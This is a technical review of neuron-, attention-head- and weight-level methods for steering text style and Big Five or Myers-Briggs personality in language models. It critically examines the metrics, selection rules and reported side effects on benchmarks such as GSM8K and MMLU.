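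The content-preservation results also depend on the embedding model. The paper's text names LaBSE as the main one, but the main results match figures that an appendix attributes to a different model, trained on paraphrases. For formal to informal, similarity rises from 74.7 without edits to 86.3 with the full method when measured with the paraphrase model, but falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89, when measured with LaBSE. By the LaBSE measure, the full method preserves less content than the unedited model in all 12 directions. The loss is between 0.01 and 0.05 in most of them, but reaches 0.12 for negative to positive and 0.16 for modern English to Shakespeare.

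With either model, a drop could come from changed style or changed meaning, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, designed a test set to expose this problem. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained a factual error. Three people rated each of the 500 rewrites. LaBSE similarity barely correlated with their ratings of content, at 0.01 overall, 0.05 for politeness and 0.15 for formality. On the outputs of existing formality systems, the correlation had been 0.69. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the successful rewrites in those outputs happened to be the ones closest to the source.

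The sample outputs that Lai and colleagues chose to show contain this kind of error. Given the impolite sentence "It's hot, open the window.", the unedited model only added "please", while sNeuron-TST produced "Do you mind if I open the window?" This is polite and avoids copying, but the speaker now offers to open the window instead of asking someone else to. In the formality example, the method dropped the writer's opening "i don't know". A style classifier would not penalise either change.

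A better measure of content preservation was available by 2025. Pauli and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the source, the rewrite and the requested style, and had it rate how well the content survived. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for politeness and 0.88 for formality. Rescoring the sNeuron-TST outputs this way would take little compute and show how many of the method's extra successes keep the original meaning.

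## Style control without switching neurons off

Zeroing neurons suppresses a style more easily than it produces one. Later methods leave the neurons on and push activations toward the target style. They differ in how they handle neurons that styles share. NAM-TST edits these neurons more gently, Causal-Steer steers along a direction that spans whole feed-forward layers, and Style Modulation Heads edits attention instead.

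### NAM-TST: shifting neurons toward the target style

Kong and colleagues argue that the same neurons often carry style and content, so switching off a style neuron can lose part of the meaning. Their method, NAM-TST, keeps such neurons in the edit but limits how far it moves them:

1. Run the model on 500 pairs of sentences that have the same content in two styles. For each neuron k, compute Δaₖ, its activation on the target style minus its activation on the source style.
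2. Ask the model to change the style of the source sentences, and compute a gradient score Gₖ for each neuron. The style neurons are the 10% with the largest |Δaₖ × Gₖ|.
3. Compute gradient scores again while the model rewrites the content and keeps the style. Neurons that stand out here are content neurons, and Kong and colleagues call a neuron in both sets "intertwined".
4. As the model writes, add λΔaₖ to each style neuron, with λ = 5. For intertwined neurons, multiply this amount by a weight that falls as the content gradient rises.

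A neuron here is a coordinate of the last layer's hidden state, not a feed-forward unit. The method selects 409 of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3 8B's residual stream, or 10%, so the edit is a steering vector with 409 non-zero entries. Only a normalisation and the output step follow, so the edit works much like a fixed bonus or penalty for each word in the vocabulary. This fits the sample outputs, where the informal rewrite gains "kinda" and the Shakespearean one gains "thee". Such an edit is also unlikely to separate two attributes that the same words express.

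NAM-TST avoids the problem of overlap between opposite styles because it uses a single list of neurons for each pair of styles, and the sign of Δaₖ sets the direction of the edit. It can therefore edit a neuron with an activation of 6.0 on formal text and 3.0 on informal text, which sNeuron-TST might leave unchanged. With λ = 5, though, making informal text formal adds 5 × 3 = 15 to the neuron's activation and raises it to 18, far above its normal value on formal text. An edit this strong doesn't fit Kong and colleagues' description of it as aligning neurons with the target style.

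The selection score also has problems. As printed, Gₖ sums the effect of each model weight on neuron k, rather than neuron k's effect on the text. The activation formula sums over a sentence's tokens, so Δaₖ partly reflects any difference in length between formal and informal sentences.

About a quarter of the style neurons were intertwined, meaning they were also counted as content neurons. Kong and colleagues don't state how many content neurons they counted, so the overlap expected by chance is unknown. If content neurons also made up 10% of all neurons, chance alone would make 10% of the style neurons intertwined. Even an overlap clearly above chance would be weak evidence that these neurons carry both style and content, because neurons that have large gradients whatever the task would tend to make both lists.

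Kong and colleagues ran a more direct test on rewrites between modern and Shakespearean English, comparing edits that left the intertwined neurons unchanged with edits that included them at reduced strength. Including them raised style accuracy from 69.2% to 72.6% for rewrites into Shakespearean English and from 80.2% to 82.4% for rewrites into modern English, while content scores fell by only 0.001. With 500 test sentences per style, gains of this size could be noise. They still suggest that a method need not exclude every shared neuron, although these neurons are shared between style and content, while those Lai and colleagues excluded were shared by two opposite styles.

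The comparison has no run that edits the intertwined neurons at full strength, so it can't show that the reduced weight protects content. That weight is 1 / log₁₀(Gₖ − G_min + ε), where G_min is the smallest content gradient among the intertwined neurons. The paper doesn't give the value of ε. If ε is 10, the least content-sensitive neuron gets a weight of 1, and a neuron whose gradient is 90 higher gets 0.5. If ε is 2, the least sensitive neuron gets a weight of 3.3, which strengthens its edit.

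The table below shows the formality results. Each cell gives style accuracy, then BLEURT, a learned score for how well a sentence preserves the meaning of a reference.

| Model and method | Informal → formal | Formal → informal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 80.0 / 0.089 | 11.2 / 0.527 |
| Llama 3 8B, sNeuron-TST | 80.8 / 0.073 | 14.4 / 0.478 |
| Llama 3 8B, NAM-TST | 92.6 / 0.678 | 28.0 / 0.567 |
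| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 99.0 / 0.636 | 39.2 / 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NAM-TST | 99.0 / 0.639 | 45.0 / 0.589 |

On Llama, NAM-TST's reported success rate in the hard direction is about twice that of sNeuron-TST, but much of this gain could come from differences in the experimental set-up. Both methods were tested with the same model, the same formality dataset and 500 test sentences per style. However, the first two rows are the original figures from Lai and colleagues, who used an off-the-shelf classifier and their own cleaning of the data. Kong and colleagues trained a new classifier and tested on a different cleaned version. Such choices also seem to have a large effect on BLEURT, which measures content preservation. No style edit could plausibly raise it from 0.089 to 0.678, and unedited Qwen already scores 0.636 in the new set-up.

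The Qwen rows are the only fair comparison, because Kong and colleagues ran both of them. On Qwen, the gain from formal to informal text was 5.8 points, a little under two standard errors assuming independent runs, and content was almost unchanged. The average gain over all eight directions was about the same. The largest gain was from neutral to toxic text, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 57.6%, but BLEURT fell from 0.541 to 0.497 and perplexity rose from 90 to 105.

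NAM-TST works around the overlap between style and content without trying to remove it. The experiments measured content and fluency but no other style, so it is unknown whether the informal rewrites also became ruder.

### Causal-Steer: cancelling content with an adapter

The simplest way to get a steering vector for formality is to subtract a model's average activation on informal text from its average on formal text. If the formal texts are mostly about finance and the informal ones about dating, the vector will also push replies toward finance. Researchers usually avoid this by collecting pairs of formal and informal texts with the same content, but such pairs are expensive to collect and don't exist for every attribute.

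Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, instead compare two versions of the model on the same input. They train one LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model) on formal text and another on informal text. The training includes a contrastive objective, which pulls the representations of same-style texts together and pushes those of different styles apart. They then run each input with and without the adapter, average the feed-forward layers' outputs over the reply, and take the difference. They flip the sign of the informal differences so that all the vectors point toward formal style.

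The method combines the vectors by keeping the eight directions along which they vary most, taking an outlier-resistant median, and scaling the result to length 1. At inference, it adds α times this vector to the output of each chosen feed-forward layer. A positive α makes the reply more formal, and a negative α makes it less formal. Wang and colleagues chose layers 18 to 23 after testing blocks of layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

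Using the same input cancels that input's content, but not the content the adapter has learned. An adapter trained on formal finance texts may steer any reply toward finance, and the contrastive objective would reward it for distinguishing finance from dating. The formality experiment can't rule this out because its data came from 16,000 pairs of sentences that already matched in content, which GPT-4.1 then turned into questions with a formal and an informal answer.

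An ablation on another attribute, conceptual complexity, suggests that averaging activations over the reply matters more than the subtraction. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the replies from 1 to 10. The full method scored 8.42 when steering toward complex replies and 2.77 when steering toward simple ones. Without the subtraction, the scores were 7.90 and 2.85. When Wang and colleagues used activations from only the last token instead of the average, the scores were 4.26 and 4.73, so most of the control was lost.

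The denoising step also has an odd justification. Wang and colleagues model each difference vector as xᵢ = v + εᵢ, where v is the style signal common to all samples and εᵢ is content noise. They expect v to lie along the directions of greatest variance, but a constant v adds nothing to the variance, so under this model those directions would capture content noise. The step makes sense if the style signal is stronger in some samples than in others, which seems likely. It does help in practice, since removing it lowered fluency from 8.41 to 7.31 when steering toward simple text.

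GPT-4.1 scored the formality of replies to everyday questions and was instructed to give standard model output a 5. Causal-Steer, the adapter method, scored 8.61 when steering toward formal and 2.22 toward informal. A simpler method, which subtracts average activations directly and averages over tokens in the same way, scored 6.83 and 2.30. Causal-Steer therefore has a clear advantage toward formal but almost none toward informal, where the simpler method's replies were also slightly more fluent (8.08 against 7.73). A separate classifier gave replies steered toward informal a 20% average probability of being formal with Causal-Steer, compared with 32% with the simpler method.

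These scores aren't comparable with the success rates for rewriting. A model answering a question has no formal source sentence to copy, which may partly explain why steering toward informal language looks so much easier here.

Unlike Kong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured a second style. They added the formality and complexity vectors together at many combinations of strength and scored each reply on both attributes. Raising the strength of either vector tended to raise both scores. They interpret this as a natural link between advanced content and formal language. That is plausible, but the scoring instructions may also contribute, because they count sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences as signs of formality.

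If formal words are themselves more complex, a cleaner vector can't remove the link between formality and complexity. A user could raise the formality coefficient and lower the complexity coefficient to keep complexity steady. Joint edits like this can separate attributes that share neurons. The smooth change in both scores suggests that this might work over a moderate range, but the paper doesn't report the loss in fluency or relevance.

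In a German test, Wang and colleagues applied English vectors to a question about whether another financial crisis was coming. They present the replies as evidence that formality control carries over between languages, but the informal reply sounds more childish than informal, and parts of it make no sense. It warns of a new "Finanzschlafmütze", roughly a "financial nightcap", and compares the economy to children building a sandcastle.

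Causal-Steer edits a direction instead of individual neurons. It tries to remove content from that direction but does not remove the overlap between style attributes.

### Style Modulation Heads: steering three attention heads

The residual stream carries information about every attribute, so a vector taken from it may contain much that is unrelated to the target. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) blame this for the incoherent text that strong steering often produces. They find that a persona first enters the stream through a few attention heads, and they steer there. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and each writes its own vector to the residual stream.

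The experiments cover six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning defeatist. For each persona, Izawa and colleagues average the model's activations over replies generated under prompts that ask for it, then subtract the average under neutral prompts. They compute this persona vector before and after every attention and feed-forward layer. Its direction changes sharply after attention layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and attention layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then stays nearly constant. Steering the outputs of these attention layers strengthened the persona substantially, while steering feed-forward outputs had little effect.

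Within the chosen layer, the persona vector v is the sum of the heads' contributions vᵢ. Each head's score is the dot product vᵢ · v. The scores add up to the squared length of v, so each one measures how much of the vector that head supplies. In Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 score highest for all six personas. In Qwen, the steering experiments use heads 3, 5 and 28 for five personas, but three different heads in layer 19 for hallucination.

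To test whether the model needs these heads, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and zeroed high-scoring heads, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. The persona score fell sharply, while zeroing random heads had little effect. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed stable.

Each head in these models outputs 128 numbers, so an edit to three heads covers 384 coordinates, about as many as the 409 in NAM-TST. The heads are almost completely shared between personas, since humour, passion and malice all use the same three. Zeroing them would weaken all these personas at once. Steering can target one persona only because each has its own direction within the heads.

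Izawa and colleagues scored each steered reply only for the persona they were targeting, so it's unknown how separate those directions are. They didn't check whether the humorous vector also makes replies more sycophantic. This is worth checking because Shen, Sun and colleagues found that steering toward a distinctive style often makes answers less truthful, which they attribute to coupled style and truth directions in certain attention heads.

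The gain in coherence is clearer. In one example of conventional steering in the residual stream, the coherence score of a humorous reply from Qwen fell from 78 out of 100 before steering to 46 at a steering strength of 1 and 11 at 1.5, while the reply became no more humorous. At a strength of 2, the model mostly repeated the word "like". Stable benchmark scores are poor evidence that steering has no side effects, because MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

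Izawa and colleagues compared steering sites by the average persona score that each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, starting from neutral prompts, the results were:

| Steering site | Humour score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward layer | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 |

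The last two rows matter most because both edits act on the same layer and differ only in how many heads they include. Across all six personas, each strengthened and suppressed, editing the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after attention reached 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

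GPT-4.1-mini scored coherence, and its scores partly measure the personas themselves. Its instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, which builds in a trade-off between coherence and the hallucination persona. Incoherent replies also were often written entirely in capital letters, especially for the passionate persona, where capitals may be part of the style. Three people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in about 92% of coherence comparisons, but each comparison paired a reply scored above 80 with one scored between 10 and 30, so the more coherent reply should usually have been obvious.

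The heads also have other functions. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered scores on MMLU and IFEval, a test of instruction following, less than steering the heads did. They conclude that harmful replies depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning and following instructions.

This clear localization may also be specific to the two main models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found influential heads in several layers and no single layer where all the persona vectors change direction. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best layer for steering depended on the persona, and the contribution scores only partly predicted which heads would work. In Gemma, steering a whole attention output could raise the persona score to its peak without lowering coherence, so restricting the edit to a few heads may help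 less there.

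## Personality: opposite traits and the cost to other abilities

Studies of style edits mostly check whether the model still writes fluently. Studies of personality edits also check whether it can still do arithmetic and answer questions, and their results disagree sharply. Two papers measured the same neuron edit on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edit lowered scores on a mathematics test by 1 to 3 points on average in one paper and by 16 to 41 points in the other.

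### NPTI: raising one pole and suppressing the other

Deng and colleagues presented the edit, neuron-based personality trait induction (NPTI), at the ICLR conference in 2025. It uses the Big Five, psychology's most common model of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Each trait has a high and a low pole, such as agreeable and disagreeable.

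To find a trait's neurons, Deng and colleagues give the model a description of someone at one pole of the trait and a question about a situation, such as whether it would lend a friend money set aside for a training course. They use about 36,000 questions per trait. For each pole, they compute the probability that a neuron activates over the generated tokens, then subtract the low-pole probability from the high-pole one to get δ. A neuron belongs to the high pole if δ is above 10 percentage points and to the low pole if it is below −10.

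To make the model agreeable, NPTI changes both sets at every token:

1. For each disagreeable neuron, it replaces the gate output n with min(0, n), so positive values become zero.
2. For each agreeable neuron, it adds γ × a₉₅ × f(δ). Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual values, γ is 1.4, and f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15))).

Making the model disagreeable swaps the roles of the two sets. The function f gives less weight to neurons that barely pass the threshold. It is 0.38 for a neuron with a difference of 10 points, so the edit adds about half of a₉₅, and 0.82 for one with a difference of 30 points, so the edit adds 1.15 times a₉₅. Because the edit adds these amounts to a neuron's current value, it can push the neuron well beyond its normal range.

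Deng and colleagues illustrate the selection with neuron 12,975 in layer 15, one of the agreeable neurons. Its values are mostly positive when the model answers agreeably, and mostly negative and close to zero when it answers disagreeably. They compare it to a "sentiment neuron" from 2017, whose positive and negative values matched positive and negative sentiment. But if the plotted values follow their definition of a neuron, the Swish function has already been applied to them, and its output never falls below about −0.28. The neuron would then be mostly active for agreeable answers and nearly inactive for disagreeable ones. The 10-point rule can also select neurons that separate the two less clearly.

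ChatGPT rated the trait in each reply from 1 to 5. The score adds the rating for replies steered toward the high end of the trait to the reversed rating (6 minus the rating) for replies steered toward the low end. The maximum is 10, and an edit with no effect scores 6. NPTI averaged 9.43, the same as a detailed personality description in the prompt, while fine-tuning reached 9.61. NPTI scored higher than the description on neuroticism (9.92 against 9.54) and lower on openness (8.50 against 9.21). Fluency, also out of 10, was 9.86 with NPTI and 9.92 with the description.

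The raters scored only the target trait, so it is unknown whether the agreeable edit also made the model more extraverted. Deng and colleagues do show that traits can be combined, but only in sample replies. When they activated the extraverted and neurotic neurons together, the replies expressed both excitement and nervousness about meeting someone who could help the model's career. They don't report how many neurons the combined traits share.

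### Two measurements of the same damage

Deng and colleagues found that NPTI only slightly reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran the edit in *DPN-LE* with the same γ of 1.4 and found far larger losses. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, from unedited scores of 77.9% in Deng and colleagues' study and 75.4% in *DPN-LE*.

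| Trait | Deng, high pole | Deng, low pole | Zheng, high pole | Zheng, low pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.8 | −4.1 | −17.6 | −66.0 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −29.3 |
| Extraversion | −1.2 | −3.4 | −14.6 | −60.3 |
| Agreeableness | −1.1 | −3.2 | −15.1 | −33.2 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 | −0.5 | −27.6 | −15.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.6 | −16.0 | −40.8 |

Zheng and colleagues don't discuss the earlier figures, and it is hard to tell which set is right. Deng and colleagues followed the test set-up in the official Llama documentation, while Zheng and colleagues don't describe their prompt or how they extracted the answers. This could matter a lot, because an edited model that chats, complains or refuses may never state a number, and would then fail the question even if it could do the sum. One team's implementation may also have been stronger than the other's. Zheng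 and colleagues copied NPTI's trait scores from the original paper, so their results don't show whether their version changed personality by the same amount.

A third measurement, by Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Static Personas*, is closer to the small losses. They tested a variant of NPTI on the same model, which lost 3.1 points on average when steered toward the high poles and 3.9 when steered toward the low ones. The figures of 16.0 and 40.8 therefore probably overstate the usual loss from this kind of edit.

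In both columns of losses, steering toward the low pole of a trait does more damage than steering toward the high pole, except for neuroticism, where the reverse is true. The more damaging poles are those furthest from a chatbot's normal manner, which is friendly, organised and calm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that steering away from this manner requires suppressing more of what the model normally does.

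Alternatively, the model may do worse because it is playing someone who would do worse. When Deng and colleagues read the answers, the neurotic model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations, and the conscientious model explained its reasoning in detail. None of the three papers reports a simple control, which would be to ask an unedited model to play each persona and give it the same test. If prompting alone lowered accuracy as much, choosing different neurons wouldn't solve the problem.

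### DPN-LE: fewer neurons and a different edit

Zheng and colleagues blame the losses on NPTI changing too many neurons, including many that do other work. Their own method, DPN-LE, selects far fewer:

1. Give the model 1,000 questions per trait, each once with a high-pole description and once with a low-pole one. Record each neuron's full activation aᵢ at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.
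2. Compute sᵢ, the neuron's average activation at the high pole minus its average at the low pole.
3. Compute the effect size, Cohen's d, as dᵢ = sᵢ / σᵢ. Here σᵢ = √((σ²_high + σ²_low) / 2), which combines the neuron's variances at the two poles.
4. Keep the neuron if |dᵢ| > 0.8 and |sᵢ| is in the top 0.5% of its layer.
5. While the model writes, add γ × sᵢ to each selected neuron to steer toward the high pole, or subtract it to steer toward the low pole.

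sᵢ is negative for neurons that are more active at the low pole, so the single formula in step 5 raises one set of neurons and lowers the other.

Suppose the cutoff for |sᵢ| is 0.5. A neuron with averages of 1.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 passes both filters, with s = 1 and d = 1. A second neuron, with averages of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 4, fails because it varies too much, with d = 0.5. A third, with averages of 0.3 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, separates the poles best, with d = 2, but fails because s is only 0.2.

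In practice, the magnitude filter accounts for nearly all of the reduction in neurons. In layer 12, between 21% and 40% of the neurons have an effect size above 0.8, depending on the trait, while the magnitude filter leaves only about 72 of the layer's 14,336 neurons (0.5%). In the examples that Zheng and colleagues chose as the noisiest, the effect-size filter removes only 1 to 4% of the neurons that pass the magnitude filter. DPN-LE therefore mainly selects neurons whose activations change a lot, some of which may have large activations in general. Neither filter measures whether a neuron also helps with arithmetic.

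Zheng and colleagues report that DPN-LE edits about 710 neurons, down from about 21,000 with NPTI, and also that it edits about 0.5% of neurons. The 710 neurons are the set for one pole, about 36 in each of the 20 edited layers. Every edit changes the sets for both poles, or about 1,420 neurons (71 per layer). That is 0.5% of the neurons in each edited layer and 0.31% of all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the model. The 21,000 figure also counts only one pole. NPTI changes about 43,000 neurons in total, or 9.5% of those in the model, so the reduction is about 97% whether one pole or both are counted.

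### What the comparison shows

Each pair of figures in the table below gives the average change toward the high pole, then toward the low pole, in percentage points. HotpotQA and TriviaQA are question-answering tests, scored here by exact match. The weighted version of DPN-LE multiplies each neuron's shift by a weight between 0.75 and 1, which is higher for larger effect sizes, so the edit is also slightly weaker.

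| | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength γ | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | −16.0 / −40.8 | −10.3 / −5.1 | −7.1 / −5.9 |
| HotpotQA | +0.5 / −1.5 | −1.6 / −1.4 | −1.0 / −1.0 |
| TriviaQA | −5.1 / −6.5 | −6.2 / −8.2 | −4.0 / −5.9 |
| Trait score | 9.43 | 8.02 | 7.84 |
| Fluency | 9.86 | 9.85 | 9.89 |

DPN-LE lowers GSM8K scores much less than NPTI does, but lowers TriviaQA scores slightly more. It also changes personality less, raising the trait score 2.0 above the no-effect score of 6, compared with 3.4 for NPTI. A weaker persona should reduce other abilities less with any method.

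Zheng and colleagues report a higher trait score for DPN-LE, 9.11, with a fluency of 9.08. To get it, they chose the strength (from 0.8 to 1.5) that gave the best trait score for each trait and pole. Both scores are still below NPTI's. The paper has no GSM8K results at those settings, so it is unknown how much accuracy DPN-LE loses when it changes personality about as much as NPTI does.

The conclusion also depends on which measurement of NPTI is right. If NPTI lowers GSM8K scores by only 1.0 and 2.6 points, as its inventors found, it does less damage than DPN-LE and changes personality more.

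NPTI did better than DPN-LE in two further comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPN-LE averaged 8.89 for trait expression, while NPTI averaged 9.47 in the original paper. In a test of matching the questionnaire answers of 300 real people, DPN-LE's total error was 6.75 and NPTI's was 3.50. The second comparison is not quite fair, because NPTI used scores from a shorter questionnaire to guide its edits.

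Even if NPTI's larger losses are accepted, we can't conclude that DPN-LE does better because its neurons are more specific to personality, since the methods differ in the number of neurons, the selection rule, the layers and the kind of edit. Their values of γ aren't comparable either. Suppose both methods edited the same value of a neuron that averages 0.6 at one pole and 0.2 at the other, with a 95th percentile of 2 and a 20-point difference in activation probability. With γ = 1.4, NPTI would add 1.4 × 2 × 0.62 ≈ 1.7. With γ = 0.8, DPN-LE would add 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.3.

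One experiment by Zheng and colleagues varies only the number of neurons, with γ fixed at 1. Raising the share of neurons selected in each layer from 0.5% to 2% lowered fluency from 9.33 to 8.13 and left the trait score almost unchanged (8.59 and 8.63). But editing more neurons at the same γ is also a larger edit, so a fairer comparison raises γ to 1.2 for the smaller set. This lowers its fluency to 8.17 and raises its trait score to 8.85, so the smaller set still has a modest advantage. For agreeableness, however, the two settings are about equal, with trait scores of 8.77 and 8.90 and fluency of 9.56 and 9.51. The experiment measured only trait expression and fluency, not arithmetic.

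### Neurons shared between poles or with other skills

Zheng and colleagues present mutually exclusive neuron sets as a main advantage of DPN-LE. NPTI's sets are also mutually exclusive, because both methods assign a neuron to a pole by the sign of a difference. Since neither method assigns any neuron to both poles, shared neurons can't explain the damage to other abilities or the difference between the methods.

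A neuron that responds to both poles can still end up on only one pole's list. When NPTI switches off a disagreeable neuron that is also active on 49% of agreeable tokens, it removes activity that the agreeable persona may depend on. DPN-LE's filter also allows such overlap. For a neuron with an effect size of exactly 0.8, the values at the two poles overlap by about 69% if both follow a normal distribution. This sharing should mainly hurt trait expression or fluency, but NPTI scores well on both, and it is less clear why sharing would hurt arithmetic.

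If personality and general skills share neurons, that would explain the lost accuracy more naturally, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure this overlap. They plotted the activations for high-pole and low-pole prompts in two dimensions and concluded that neurons between the two clusters serve both personality and general knowledge. But each point represents a prompt, so the plot can't show which neurons serve both.

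*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that some neurons affect all four of the general tasks it studied in the same direction, and that others help one task and hurt another. This doesn't establish whether personality neurons are among them. One could test that by leaving the neurons that matter for GSM8K out of the personality edit. If this protected accuracy better than leaving out the same number of random neurons, with the total size of the edit held constant, the likely cause of the accuracy loss would be neurons shared between personality and arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues suggest excluding reasoning neurons in future work.

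### Does a trait use the same neurons in every situation?

Wei and colleagues applied NPTI's 10-point rule separately to questions on 30 topics, such as money, dating and politics. For each topic, they made a vector of the selected neurons' activation probabilities, with zeros for all other neurons, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as two different traits. Similar topics lay close together, so the differences between topics are not just noise.

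They interpret this as evidence that personality in language models depends on the situation, as it does in people. But text about money and text about dating activate different neurons whatever the writer's personality, and the plot uses raw activation probabilities. Comparing the differences between the two poles across topics would be more convincing, because it would cancel much of the effect of topic.

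Their method, IRIS, steers with these topic-specific neurons. It compares a new question's activation pattern with each topic's and converts the 30 similarities into weights that sum to 1. Each neuron's boost is a weighted sum over the topics it was selected for. IRIS also suppresses the opposite pole's neurons for every topic whose weight exceeds 0.10.

However, the printed formula makes the weights nearly equal. The method takes the softmax of cosine similarities, so the weight for topic t is e^(similarity to t) divided by the sum of that quantity over all topics. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible weight is e / (e + 29) ≈ 0.086. No topic would reach the 0.10 threshold, so IRIS would suppress no neurons. A neuron selected for all 30 topics would get the full boost, while one selected for three would get roughly a tenth of it. IRIS would then favour neurons that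 respond to a trait in every situation, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. The code may scale the similarities differently, but two of the paper's results fit this reading. Fluency hardly changed when the threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.20, as expected if neither setting suppressed anything. And on agreeableness questions from the original test set, the two topics with the highest weights included the one a trained classifier chose only 6.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

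On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IRIS raised the average trait score from NPTI's 9.43 to 9.59, with the same fluency. The gain came mostly from openness, which rose from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly. On Gemma 3 12B, the average rose from 9.55 to 9.86. If IRIS did this without suppressing any neurons, strong control doesn't require switching off the neurons for the opposite trait. Leaving them on may also help fluency, which improved when Wei and colleagues raised the threshold from its lowest values so that the method suppressed fewer neurons.

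### Personality subnetworks

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (ICLR 2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues study individual weights instead of neurons. For each persona, they score each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input on text in that persona. For each output of a layer, they keep the highest-scoring weights, often the top 40%, and set the rest to zero. The list of weights to keep is called a mask, and switching masks changes the model's persona.

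Ye and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with the Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme with four two-way scales, such as introvert versus extravert. The masks for opposite poles were almost identical, differing by 0.75% to 1.34% on average. Even so, the pruned model took on the intended type in 43.75% of cases under one scoring rule and 75% under another, which would be 7 and 12 of the 16 types. Opposite personas can therefore share nearly all the weights they keep and still behave differently. It is unclear how much of the roughly 1% difference reflects personality, because they don't compare masks made from two samples of text in the same persona.

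To separate opposite personas further, they introduce contrastive pruning, which first chooses the weights for one persona, such as power-seeking, and then bars the opposite persona from using any of them. The two masks therefore again share no weights, which is possible only if each keeps at most half the weights. The table shows the percentage of times Llama-3-8B chose the answer that fits the persona.

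| Persona | First scoring rule, standard → contrastive | Second scoring rule, standard → contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 57.0 → 58.5 | 59.5 → 60.5 |
| Wealth-seeking | 64.0 → 69.5 | 65.5 → 66.0 |
| Hallucination | 86.0 → 94.0 | 87.5 → 96.0 |

Disjoint masks may not explain all of the gains, because contrastive pruning also ranks weights by how much they differ between the two personas. That ranking might help even if the masks could overlap.

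Ye and colleagues also applied contrastive pruning to two related personas, power-seeking and wealth-seeking. The Jaccard overlap between their masks fell from 0.40 to 0.18 with the first scoring rule and from 0.24 to 0.16 with the second. If each mask keeps 40% of the weights, two random masks would have an overlap of about 0.25. Both new overlaps are below this chance level, so they show how strongly contrastive pruning pushes the masks apart but are weak evidence of how the model stores the two personas.

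Pruning appears to do little harm to other abilities, lowering accuracy by at most 1.6 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 2.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. But the unpruned model scored only 37.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

The most useful result on whether personality dimensions share weights comes from a restoration experiment. Llama-3-8B normally answers as an ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging), and the researchers used a mask to make it an INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving). They then restored one weight matrix at a time. Restoring the matrix that computes the gates in layer 3 changed the perceiving–judging score from 15–4 to 6–13, back toward the model's normal type. The researchers interpret such reversals as evidence that particular layers implement particular dimensions of personality.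 However, restoring the same matrix also changed the thinking–feeling score from 3–17 to 9–11, which can't be a return to normal because ENFJ and INFP are both feeling types. Restoring this one matrix shifted all four scales, which suggests that they share it.

### Low overlap between traits does not guarantee clean control

The five traits can also interfere with each other. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a simpler task, in which the model reads one of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and names the Big Five trait it describes. For each trait, they ranked feed-forward neurons by how well a high pre-activation value at the last token distinguished that trait's statements from the others.

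The top 10% of neurons for any two traits overlapped far less than expected by chance. The ranking method makes low overlap more likely, because a neuron with high values on extraversion statements ranks poorly for agreeableness, where those statements count as errors.

Harada and Hamada then took the top 30% of neurons for each trait, setting the target trait's neurons to very high values and the neurons for the statement's true trait to very low ones. When they made this edit in layer 16 alone, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state usually switched to the target trait, and seldom to a third one. The model's own answers were much harder to control. Editing layer 16 alone almost never produced the target answer, so they edited neurons throughout the model. With this wider edit, extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. When the target was agreeableness or neuroticism,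 the model often answered "extraversion" instead. Conscientiousness and openness responded only weakly.

These results show that editing neuron sets can produce the wrong attribute even when the sets overlap less than random ones. However, the edited sets were three times as large as those used to measure overlap, and extraversion, the trait that repeatedly appeared by mistake, had relatively high overlap with several of the others. The results also don't show that NPTI or DPN-LE has the same problem, because naming a trait is different from expressing it.

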